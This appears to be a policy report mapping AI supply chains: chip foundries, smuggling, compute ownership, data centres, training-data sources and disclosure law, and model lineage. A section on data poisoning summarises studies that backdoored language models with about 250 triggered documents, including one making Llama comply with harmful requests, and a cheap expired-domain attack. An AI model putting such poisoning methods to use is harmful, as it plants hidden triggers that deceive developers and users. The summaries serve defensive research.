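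Ordering chips through a front company is a security risk when export rules forbid sales to the real buyer. The foundry can check the company's registration and owners, but a front company's paperwork can be in order. The design gives some clues, because a large processor with connections for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is probably an AI accelerator, even if the order form describes it as something else. A foundry that receives such a design from a small, unfamiliar firm has good reason to ask who will buy the chips. A public supply-chain map could help by showing whether the firm has any visible products, data centres or customers that would explain the order. It would not reveal that an established company was secretly reselling some of its chips.

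HBM is easier to supervise because only a handful of companies worldwide, mostly accelerator designers, need to buy it as a separate part. CNAS therefore proposes that the United States allow sales only to an approved list of buyers. This would be harder for logic chips, which far more companies design and order.

Tampering is a different problem because an altered chip may still reach the right customer. Buyers test whether a chip does what it should, but a hidden circuit triggered only by a rare signal could pass every such test. An inspector can remove a chip's layers one by one and compare them with the design, but this destroys the chip and reveals little about others from the same batch. It also requires a trustworthy copy of the design, which might itself contain the alteration. By the criteria in the previous section, tampering with a common accelerator would have wide reach, high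 privilege and low detectability. Although a map cannot detect the altered circuit, it can list everyone who handled the design or the chip. Investigators can use that list to decide where to look and, if they find something, which other products to check.

### The data that would add most

The total number of parts in use is fairly easy to estimate from two public figures. At eight stacks of HBM per package, 3.2 million Blackwell packages contain about 26 million stacks, not counting any damaged during packaging. This estimate is probably right to within the error in Nvidia's estimated shipments. The same method gives 6.4 million processor dies, at two per package.

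It does not show who supplied the stacks, the gap that remained in the record for SK hynix and Nvidia. The most useful addition would therefore be data on each supplier's HBM output and how much of it each customer has reserved. Outsiders can already estimate the suppliers' overall market shares well enough to rank them.

The second series would give packaging capacity by supplier and customer. TSMC is known to dominate packaging, but less is known about how it divides its capacity among customers, and the revision to Google's forecast shows how much that can matter. A third series would give the capacity of each advanced foundry line, how fully it is running, and when new lines open. Outsiders already estimate these fairly well from investment plans and construction, so official figures would mainly make the estimates more accurate. A smaller series should cover film and substrates, including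 output, stocks and the progress of rival products through customers' tests.

Allocation data would also let officials check whether chip sales to China take capacity away from the American market, which is nearly impossible today. American rules let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China if exporters certify that the sales don't do this. CNAS doubts that anyone could credibly certify it, because the H200 draws on the same limited wafers, memory and packaging as newer chips. When uncertainty over the rules held up H200 sales in March 2026, Nvidia moved some of its TSMC capacity to Vera Rubin, which American customers had already ordered. Officials could test an exporter's claim if they could see how TSMC's and SK hynix's output was divided between products.

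## Who controls the computing power, and what keeps it running?

An accelerator in a data centre has an owner, who paid for it; an operator, who keeps the building and the machines running; a tenant, who has a contract for the computing power; and a user, who runs programs on it. One company can fill all four roles, as Google does when it trains its Gemini models in its own data centres, or several companies can share them. Microsoft, for example, rents some capacity from neoclouds, which are cloud companies that specialise in AI chips, and rents it out to its own customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. The neocloud is then the owner and usually the operator, Microsoft is the tenant, and Microsoft's customer is the user.

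A map has to record all four because trouble can start with any of them. If the neocloud goes bankrupt, lenders may claim the chips, which companies sometimes use as collateral. If the cooling fails, the operator has to deal with it. If Microsoft gives up its contract, its customers lose access to the machines even though the equipment still works. And anyone who suspects that a cluster is training a dangerous model needs to find the user.

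A single data centre may need several entries for ownership alone. Outside investors own part of Colossus 2, the SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) data centre in Memphis, but Epoch AI credits all of it to the company. Oracle mostly leases its data centres and spends its capital on the equipment inside, so the building and the chips have different owners.

### One developer, several clouds

Anthropic owns very little of the hardware it uses. In 2025 it rented mainly from Amazon and Google, and in 2026 it added SpaceX and CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Google and SpaceX also develop competing models. Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's processors, and moving work from one kind to another can mean rewriting software.

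Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same theoretical peak speed in 8-bit calculations. It estimates that Anthropic had about 1.19 million at the end of 2025. About 470,000 of these were at a single Amazon campus in New Carlisle, Indiana. Although Anthropic had four landlords, a shutdown of that campus alone would have cut its computing power by about 39% (27% to 56%, given the uncertainty in the total).

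The evidence for the total is weak. Its main source is a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts (GW) of data-centre capacity, against OpenAI's 1.9 GW. That would make Anthropic's capacity about three quarters of OpenAI's, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing in 2025. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or its chips may be cheaper or less efficient. The two companies may also count different things in their accounts.

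Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five developers at the end of 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents used (median) | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Amazon, Google |
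| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | SpaceXAI and outside investors |

The range for Google DeepMind is wide because outsiders do not know how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, its other products and its cloud customers.

### From sales figures to owners

Estimates of who owns the computing power start from chip companies' financial accounts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* combines reported revenue with estimated prices and what the companies disclose about shipments. For most of its estimates, the top of the 90% range is about twice the bottom. The estimates are most certain for Nvidia and least certain for Amazon, whose chips get little analyst coverage.

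The next step is to divide the chips among buyers. Nvidia discloses only totals for groups of customers. For example, its five largest cloud and internet customers, the hyperscalers, accounted for slightly over half of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to January 2026. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership describes splitting such totals using analysts' estimates, then comparing the results with each buyer's capital spending. If Meta had kept an 11% share of Nvidia's data-centre sales in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending. Epoch AI thought this unlikely during an AI boom and raised its estimate of Meta's share to about 13%.

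Large buyers also get discounts, so their share of the chips exceeds their share of the revenue. If they make up a fraction *h* of the market and pay a fraction *d* less per chip than everyone else, each dollar buys them

(1 − *hd*) / (1 − *d*)

times as many chips as the average price implies. With half the market and a 10% discount, that is 1.06 times as many.

Using this method, Epoch AI finds that Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone has about a quarter of the AI computing power sold since 2022, according to *Who owns the world's compute?*, and about three quarters of Google's computing power comes from its own TPUs. Competition authorities may have trouble tracking how control shifts among such companies. The OECD warns that some partnerships, and deals in which a company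 hires a rival's staff instead of buying the rival, are too small to trigger merger notification.

These figures change when someone finds a mistake. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that Epoch had not subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category, which inflated the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%. The correction implies a total of roughly 20 million. The five developers in the table used about 6.1 million, so most AI computing power was used for other things, such as choosing advertisements or serving other cloud customers. The list of owners also differs greatly from the list of users. OpenAI, for example, probably used more computing power than any other developer but owned almost none.

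### From a photograph to megawatts

Sales figures do not show where the chips are. To find them, Epoch AI looks for large data centres in news reports, company announcements and satellite images. Cooling units with fans on top, rows of diesel generators and a nearby electrical substation together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for data centres then uses the cooling equipment to estimate IT power, the electricity that the computing equipment can draw:

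IT power = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. A cooling unit's capacity depends on its type, its size and the number and diameter of its fans. At a Google building in Omaha, the estimated capacity of seven cooling towers with two fans each was 210.5 megawatts (MW), almost exactly the capacity in the permit.

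Estimating a site's computing power from its electrical power requires knowing which chips it uses. Suppose the cooling at a site suggests 100 MW of IT power. Each chip in Nvidia's GB200 servers accounts for about 2,090 watts, including its share of the other equipment, so the site could hold about 48,000 of them, equivalent in computing power to 121,000 H100s. If the owner had used Amazon's Trainium2 chips instead, the site would be equivalent to only about 75,000 H100s. When Epoch AI has no direct information about the chip type, it infers it from what the owner was buying about three months earlier.

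Researchers can check estimates of a data centre's power against permits and company statements. Diesel generators pollute, so American data centres normally need an air-quality permit, which usually lists the number and size of the generators. At OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, where Oracle owns the chips, figures from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 MW of total power per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

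The cooling model can produce large errors. Epoch AI got an impossible 1.5 GW for one building at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin when it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard data centres have no visible fans outside. Where other evidence existed, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of the reference value, but Epoch AI had adjusted the model to fit those references, so errors may be larger at new sites. In a broader analysis, Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which gives a range of 71 to 140 MW for the 100 MW site.

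In late November 2026, Epoch AI listed 96 sites with a combined 15.1 GW of IT power. Amazon's New Carlisle campus drew the most, at 1,037 MW, followed by Colossus 2 at 946 MW and Abilene at 824 MW. Colossus 2 had the most computing power of the three, equivalent to 1.11 million H100s, compared with 1.02 million at Abilene and 818,000 at New Carlisle. New Carlisle had the least because Amazon's chips do less computing per watt.

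The list covers an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%, and most of its sites are in the United States. Many countries publish fewer permits, and smaller sites attract less news. SemiAnalysis, the research firm whose factory estimates CNAS used, also tracks data centres by satellite, but it sells its model to companies rather than publishing it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

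### Computing power out of sight

The gaps matter for safety because the machines are one of the few things outsiders could notice if a developer trained a powerful model in secret. Epoch AI estimates that 1 million H100-equivalents could carry out dozens of training runs at once on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's model from 2023. If "dozens" means at least 24, one run needs no more than about 42,000 H100-equivalents. A data centre with as many of these per megawatt as the Abilene site would need less than 50 MW for that run, and Epoch AI says it is likely to miss data centres under 100 MW. The largest runs now need far more, so satellites are better at finding a secret project at the frontier than one that repeats older work.

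Countries that agreed to limit large training runs would face the same difficulty. Images could expose a huge undeclared site, but at a declared site, inspectors would need access to records of what the machines were running.

Export controls already depend on knowing where chips are. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure would be about a third of China's computing power, and the top of the range would be more than half.

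Epoch AI estimated the total from both ends of the trade. For chips leaving legal channels, it added up the allegations in indictments and journalism, about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and scaled up that figure to account for undetected smuggling. Two cases make up almost 90% of the alleged 282,000. One involves employees of the server maker Supermicro, and the other involves the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. Courts have not yet tested most of the claims. The share of smuggling that is detected is even less certain. Epoch AI assumes about 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allows for a range of 10% to 80%.

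At the other end, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers in China by the volume each one handled. The first method gave a median of 530,000 and the second 700,000, and Epoch AI averaged the two. Averaging narrows the range, but some of the same cases appear in both estimates, so the true uncertainty is probably wider than the published range.

Epoch AI reports that ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, reached a similar total of 452,000, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk started from an estimate by CNAS and Epoch AI based its resale method on the same work. CNAS (2025) relied partly on 132 listings for restricted chips in three Chinese online marketplaces, and called the stock figures in those listings patchy and probably unreliable.

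### Registries and location checks

The Megaspeed case shows how a chip registry could help officials track processors. The company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but when Nvidia catalogued the servers at its sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. Some of the missing 50,000 may have been in storage or transit. With a registry of serial numbers and locations, officials could routinely make this comparison for every large buyer. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the US Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its list of restricted companies that month.

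The Chip Security Act would go some way towards a registry. A House of Representatives committee passed the bill in March 2026, and Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* describes provisions for verifying chips' locations and requiring manufacturers to report suspected diversion. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that in early December the last of the lawmakers whose approval the Act needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, but it had not yet become law. This version would let the Commerce Department choose between location tracking and inventory monitoring.

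On 30 November Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which can locate processors for US government audits. Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had earlier called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister has said data centres there must disclose their chip imports and power use. Neither measure creates a public register.

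A location check would not reveal that a Chinese company was renting chips in Malaysia. American rules generally allowed such rentals until recently. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule that requires a licence when a data centre anywhere provides more than a set amount of computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or certain other countries. The rule applies even if the company uses an intermediary. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that it can also apply to chips already in place if their use changes.

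The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its total is about 15,800, and roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. They would draw little more than 1 MW, about 1% of the power of a 100 MW site, and satellite images could not show who was renting them.

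The rule therefore requires exporters to obtain and keep records of how a data centre checks its customers. If the data centre refuses to provide the information, the exporter is presumed to have known of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's summary. For shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, American-owned recipients can avoid the licence requirement by reporting every month. Officials will learn a good deal about data centres' customers this way, but the records can't inform a public map unless someone publishes them.

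### Turbines, transformers and batteries

A data centre cannot run its chips until the equipment that supplies its electricity is in place. *Supply Chain, Energy, and AI Nexus* (2026), from the American research institute RAND, lists 220 components of this equipment, 113 on the grid side and 107 at the data centre. They range from gas turbines and large transformers to switchboards and batteries.

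RAND ranked critical components by a composite indicator of supply-chain vulnerability, which includes supplier concentration, the number of importers, trade volatility and signs of falling imports. Generating equipment generally ranked as more vulnerable than transmission equipment. Steam turbines, gas turbines and solar panel parts were among the most vulnerable.

The indicator is limited by the customs data behind it. Geothermal wells rank near the top, but the trade code RAND used for them covers complete drilling and production platforms, while companies probably import most wells in pieces. The codes for cables and wind equipment also include other products. RAND asks for more detailed trade data on turbines and transformers, and for reasonable requirements to report where key electrical equipment comes from.

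Some developers hope to skip the queue for a grid connection by generating power on site. RAND found that this may avoid delays over permits and transmission lines, but the turbines and many other parts come from the same strained suppliers that power companies use. These developers can therefore end up in the same queue for turbines as power companies.

In RAND's illustrative scenarios, disruptions to key grid-side components would cut available net generating capacity by roughly 7% to 31% by 2030, and disruptions to battery components would cut effective on-site capacity by about 8%. These reductions are relative to a base case with no additional delays, so they measure capacity missing from the 2030 total, not existing power stations shutting down. They are not forecasts, because the scenarios assume that the disruptions happen.

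Back-up generators protect a site from shorter failures, but not always fully. Epoch AI notes that their capacity is sometimes far below a site's peak demand, increasingly so at the largest AI data centres. If the grid failed, such a site would have to shut down some of its machines. Permits often state generator capacity, and recording it would help to show which tenants are exposed to such shutdowns.

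### When one region fails

A software fault can also stop a data centre whose power and chips are working. On 20 October 2025, a fault in Amazon's cloud region in northern Virginia took down Snapchat, the messaging app Signal and the AI search service Perplexity, among many others. Amazon traced the fault to an automated system that had emptied the internet address record of a database service, DynamoDB, so other programs could not find it.

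Perplexity offers models from several developers, but that did not help while its own service was down. To see the risk, customers would have needed to know which cloud region ran the application and which shared services it called. A list of Perplexity's model suppliers would have made the business look well protected.

Two chatbots hosted by different companies may fail together if both rely on the same region. Services from a single provider may fail separately, provided they run in different regions and share no central system. Providers know which customers run in each region, and customers can publish where their own services run, but outsiders usually learn that two services depend on the same region only when both go down together.

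### Who is using which cluster, and for what?

Outsiders can often find a large data centre, estimate its power and name its owner, but it is harder to identify who uses it. Epoch AI says that even a perfect analysis of a site may not reveal its users or what share each has, because the contracts are often secret. New Carlisle is an exception, since many reports name Anthropic as the customer.

Governments have the same problem. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how Chinese companies use computing power unless cloud providers have to identify their customers. The November rule is a step toward such a requirement for large foreign rentals.

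The purpose of a site's computing power is the hardest thing to establish. OpenAI split its computing power roughly evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024, but those company-wide figures don't show what any one site was doing. Cooling towers look the same whether the chips are used for research or for serving customers. A cloud company knows its tenants from its contracts, but it may not know whether a cluster is training a new model or answering questions. If the tenant resells capacity, the tenant may not know either.

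## Where does the training data come from?

A developer keeps its copy of the training data even if the supplier closes, so training data is more like the numpy software library than like chips or electricity. The greater danger, compared with losing the supplier, is that the copy contains a fault or something an attacker planted.

### Six kinds of source

Much of the text used to train language models comes from the web. Developers gather some of it with crawlers, programs that download pages automatically, such as Anthropic's ClaudeBot and OpenAI's GPTBot. They also use ready-made collections, above all Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages compiled by a non-profit organisation. Common Crawl is probably the most widely used data supplier. Most developers say they use it, according to *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by the AI Accountability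 Lab at Trinity College Dublin. But they do not say which of its dated versions they used, and no developer had listed the sites its own crawler visited. Some, including Mistral, did not name their crawler, so site owners could not block it by name.

Publishers, image libraries and other content owners license their collections to developers, and some license to several. Reddit, for example, has licensed its users' posts to both Google and OpenAI. The public usually learns of such deals from press releases. Anthropic lists purchased datasets and "physical texts" among the material it gets from third parties.

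User data comes from a developer's own customers, so developers don't normally have this source in common. Anthropic trains on conversations that users submit as feedback or have agreed to share, and on conversations it flags for breaking its rules. Developers typically disclose that they train on user data, but not how much data they get this way.

Paid workers write sample answers, compare a model's responses and correct its mistakes. A few companies recruit these workers for several leading developers at once. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes a passage in which Anthropic mentions "data-labeling services and paid contractors" without naming any.

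Developers also buy training environments. These are simulated workplaces, such as a copy of an online shop, where a model attempts tasks and a program scores the results. TechCrunch reported in September 2025 that start-ups and established data-labelling firms were both building them for AI developers. If a supplier sells the same environment to several developers, a mistake in its scoring program could cause all their models to learn the same faulty behaviour. No public list shows which developers buy from which suppliers.

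The last source is synthetic data, the output of other models. A developer may generate it with its own models or with a competitor's. Training one model on another's answers is called distillation. OpenAI says it increasingly uses synthetic data. A fault in the model that generates the data can pass to the new model even if the two have no original training documents in common.

### The fault in LAION-5B

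LAION-5B shows how hard it is to trace a fault once a dataset has spread. LAION, a German non-profit, released it in 2022 as a list of about 5.85 billion links to images on the web, with their captions. Anyone could download the list, fetch the images and train a model on them.

In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that he had found 3,226 entries suspected of linking to images of child sexual abuse. Outside organisations confirmed about a thousand of them. Suspected entries made up one in 1.8 million, far too few to find by looking at samples. The true number was probably higher, because many links had stopped working and his main method could only detect images that child-protection organisations already knew.

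LAION withdrew the dataset, and in August 2024 it released a version without 2,236 links that matched those organisations' lists. This did not change the models already trained on the old version. The best known was Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator whose weights anyone could download. Thiel recommended that sites stop distributing models based on it that lacked safeguards. Runway, which had released the model, removed it from Hugging Face in 2024, but people who had already downloaded the weights still had them.

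Nobody could list all the affected models. LAION had no record of who used its links, and developers had no general duty to say what they had trained on. People had also built many models from Stable Diffusion 1.5 without using LAION-5B themselves, so some may not have known that the warning applied to them. A component map could have linked the dataset to the base model and its derived models, but only where their makers had declared their sources.

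### How few documents can poison a model

Those images got into LAION-5B by accident, but an attacker could use the same route deliberately. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical*, Carlini and colleagues (2023) pointed out that some links in such datasets lead to expired web domains, and that whoever buys a domain can replace its images. They calculated that $60 would have been enough to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, a smaller predecessor of LAION-5B.

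*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker must poison a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (individual weights) from scratch. They used about 20 tokens, or pieces of text, per parameter, so the largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each of these documents began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The researchers also varied the amount of clean data for the two smaller sizes and trained every combination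 three times, for 72 models in total.

A successfully poisoned model writes normally until the trigger appears in its input, then produces gibberish. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. Earlier work had assumed 0.1%, which for the same model would be about 155,000 documents of that length.

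Gibberish is easy to measure but not very useful to most attackers. In a smaller experiment, Souly and colleagues trained an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their percentage of the training data, but further training on clean data gradually weakened the switching behavior.

The researchers also poisoned the data used for fine-tuning, the later stage of training that makes a model helpful and teaches it to refuse dangerous requests. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B learned to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them, and success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Complying with such requests is more worrying than producing gibberish, but an attacker would need access to the fine-tuning data, which is harder to reach than the open web.

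The experiments undermine the idea that a large dataset is safe because it dilutes poisoned documents. They do not show that 250 web pages could compromise a frontier model. Such models are much larger than 13 billion parameters, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern continues at larger scales or holds for complex behaviours such as writing insecure code. The developer might also filter out the planted pages, or later training might remove their effect. Anthropic adds that attackers were already limited mainly by the difficulty of getting their text into a training set, not by the number of documents.

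The Atlantic Council's *Securing data in the AI supply chain* explains that access controls and encryption do not solve the problem of poisoned training data, and that developers need ways to filter it. These measures can protect a developer's copy of a dataset, but they do not remove poisoned data that was already there when the developer received it.

### When a customer buys into the supplier

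Souly and colleagues note that fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, although researchers have studied this risk less than the risk from poisoned web pages. Developers would also feel the loss of these contractors sooner than the loss of other data suppliers, because they keep ordering new work from them.

Meta's purchase of 49% of Scale AI in June 2025 made AI developers' dependence on data contractors visible. Within days, Reuters reported that Google, Scale AI's largest customer, planned to leave. Google had intended to pay Scale AI about $200 million that year. OpenAI also said it was winding down its work with Scale AI. Customers had reason to worry about secrecy, because the tasks a developer sends to a contractor reveal which skills it is trying to improve. In July, Scale AI laid off 14% of its staff.

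The episode revealed how much a developer spends with one data supplier and that the developer thought it could do without that supplier. Outsiders rarely learn either fact. Google had been looking for other contractors before the deal. A smaller developer without a second contractor might have had to delay its work or send its plans to a company half-owned by Meta.

Scale AI's rivals gained from the change. According to Reuters, one rival, Surge AI, had already earned more than $1 billion in 2024, compared with Scale AI's $870 million. Another, Mercor, recruits doctors, lawyers and other professionals to train models, and investors valued it at $10 billion in October 2025. Cen and colleagues name Scale AI and Mercor as typical data suppliers. These figures date from 2025 and come mostly from private companies' statements or unnamed sources, so they are not a reliable guide to current market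 shares. Two contractors may also hire some of the same freelancers, just as Nvidia and AMD probably use the same foundry.

### What the law makes public

The European Union and California both require developers to publish information about training data. The EU's AI Act requires a summary for each general-purpose model, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the fields. The amount of detail depends on the source:

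- For public datasets, the developer must name any that makes up more than 3% of the public data it used of that type, such as text or images. At most 33 datasets of each type can exceed this threshold.
- For licensed collections, it need only say that it has licences and for which types of data.
- It must name other private datasets only if their use is already publicly known.
- For its own crawling, it must name the crawler, give the dates and list the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content taken. Small companies can list fewer.
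- For user data, it must say which of its products the data came from.
- For synthetic data, it must name the general-purpose models that produced it if they are on the market.

Data labelled by paid workers belongs under "other sources", where a general description is enough and the developer does not have to name the contractor. The template has no separate entry for training environments.

California's AB 2013 has applied since 1 January 2026 and covers generative AI systems released since the start of 2022. Developers must post a "high-level summary of the datasets" (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 3111*), including the datasets' sources or owners, the number and types of data points, and whether the data includes copyrighted material or personal information. They must also disclose whether they bought or licensed the data and whether they used synthetic data. The law also requires them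 to explain how they cleaned or modified the data and to give the dates of collection and first use, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). xAI has challenged the law in court.

As written, California's law requires more disclosure about suppliers than the EU's does, because "sources or owners" could include every licensor. But developers have responded with categories. PYMNTS compared two companies' disclosures, one of them Anthropic's, and found that neither identified a specific dataset or source. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* likewise refers to public data, data from partners, contributions from users and trainers, and synthetic data.

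OpenAI's EU summary for GPT-5.5 gives too little information to map where the model's training data came from. The AI Accountability Lab notes that Common Crawl is the only large public dataset the summary describes. On private data, OpenAI writes "N/A" in the field for publicly known datasets and says only that it worked with third parties "spanning a diverse set of domains and contexts". OpenAI uses almost the same words for GPT-6 Astra.

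| Map field | EU template | AB 2013 | GPT-5.5 summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Large public datasets and some others by name; no licensors or labour contractors | Sources or owners, in a high-level summary | Common Crawl; no private supplier |
| Item | Type of data and general content | Types of data points | Text, image, video and audio from private third parties |
| Quantity | One of three broad ranges for each type, all sources combined | Number of data points, which may be a range | Highest range for all four types |
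| Dates | Latest collection date, and the period of crawling | Collection period and first use | No collection dates for Common Crawl |
| Place of work | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Substitutes and time to switch | Not required | Not required | Not required |

The quantity field is too coarse to measure dependence on particular suppliers. Its middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, a factor of 10,000, and the field doesn't break down the amount by supplier.

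Developers were slow to publish even this much. In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) found four summaries and a similar document from Microsoft, as reported in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. Enforcement began on 2 August, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Later that month, the EU's AI Office sent information requests to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. By early December, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* had found 80 summaries and considered that another 46 models lacked one.

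The lab grades each summary, but a summary with a good grade may not help someone map the supply chain. GPT-5.5 received a D+, while Bria AI received an A for usefulness for an image model trained only on licensed data. The template requires hardly any detail about licensed data.

### Names or categories?

Knowing only the categories of training data a company used is almost useless for security. Kieran Maynard, a blogger who compared several EU summaries, found that Meta, OpenAI and xAI all answered yes to using public, licensed, private third-party, crawled, user and synthetic data. If someone discovered a poisoned dataset, those answers would not show which of the three had used it.

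Developers should therefore name every public dataset they use, with its version. The 3% threshold is too high for this purpose. A developer that trains on 10 trillion tokens of public text could leave out a dataset of nearly 300 billion tokens, about 700,000 times the size of the poison in Souly and colleagues' experiment. With a full list, anyone could have found many of the models trained on LAION-5B within hours. Attackers would learn little from it about the big collections, since they already know that most developers use Common Crawl. It might draw their attention to small datasets with few maintainers, but the people who rely on those datasets most need a warning. Publishers of datasets can reduce the risk by attaching a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that no longer matches if somebody alters a file.

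The case for naming contractors in public is weaker. A public list would show whether several developers depend on the same firm, but it would also help a spy choose which firm to infiltrate. A contractor that discovers a malicious worker can warn its customers directly, provided it is willing to admit the problem. With a confidential register, a regulator could check that the contractor had warned them, and could publish how many developers use each contractor without naming the firms. Secrecy would give little protection to Scale AI or Mercor, whose business with AI developers is already well known, but it could protect a small company that writes the examples used to train a model to refuse requests.

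## Which models and software do other systems rest on?

Anyone who builds on another company's model also depends on the data used to train it, usually without seeing any of that data. A product can depend on a model in several ways, some of which leave little evidence.

### How a model passes on its traits

Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so the derived model keeps much of what the base model learned, which can include its mistakes and any trigger an attacker planted in its training data. Adapters and quantisation need less computation and change the base model even less. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that works alongside the base model, and it may fail with a newer version of that model. Quantisation stores the same weights with fewer digits so the model fits on a smaller computer.

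Merging combines the weights of models that have the same design. In the simplest version, each weight of the new model is an average,

*w* = α*w*ᴬ + (1 − α)*w*ᴮ

where α is the share taken from model A. Merging needs no training data, so the person who does it may know nothing about the data behind either parent.

Distillation trains a new model on another model's answers without copying its weights. The new model picks up only the skills and errors that appear in those answers, so it misses any that the questions did not elicit.

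A product that accesses a hosted model through an API uses whichever version the provider is running that day. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) cites a test in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months, and users could not return to the earlier version. But a provider can also fix a fault for every customer at once, which nobody could do for the downloaded copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5.

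| Route | What the product takes over | If the supplier withdraws the model | What could reveal the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, adapters, quantisation | All or most of the base model's weights | Existing copies keep working | Similar weights, if both models are public |
| Merging | A mixture of the parents' weights | Existing copies keep working | Similarity to each parent's weights |
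| Distillation | Imitated answers | The new model keeps working, but its developer gets no fresh answers | The supplier's account records; similar answers |
| Hosted access | The provider's current model | The product stops or has to switch | The provider's customer records; statements by either company |

### Two million models and their declared parents

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) made the map of Hugging Face mentioned earlier, in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*. They collected the public records of all 1.86 million models then on the site. One kind of tag in these records identifies a model's parent and how the model was derived from it. Linking each child to its parent produces family trees. The tree for one of IBM's Granite models has 147 members over five generations. The Granite model itself has 18 children, 13 of them quantised copies, and only two of the 18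 have descendants. Some chains elsewhere on the site run to nearly 40 generations.

Among 320,065 pairs of a parent model and a model derived from it, 15% (about 48,000) had different licences. Most changes were from restrictive terms, such as those for Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama models, to permissive ones, and some may break the parent's licence. A derived model's card, the document that describes it, is on average about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derived models have cards whose wording suggests that software wrote them.

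Laufer and colleagues found these traits by comparing uploaders' descriptions of the models. They did not test how the models behave, so their trees show where a fault in a base model could have spread but not whether it survived.

The trees are also incomplete, because a model without a parent tag looks like a base model. Two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen1.5 appear as unrelated families. Closed models are absent. Missing tags matter more in longer chains. If uploaders declared a parent 90% of the time, independently of one another, the record would be complete for 59% of chains with five links (0.9⁵) and 35% of chains with ten. The true rate is unknown, and a single missing tag near the top of a tree hides the whole branch below it from anyone who wants to send out a warning.

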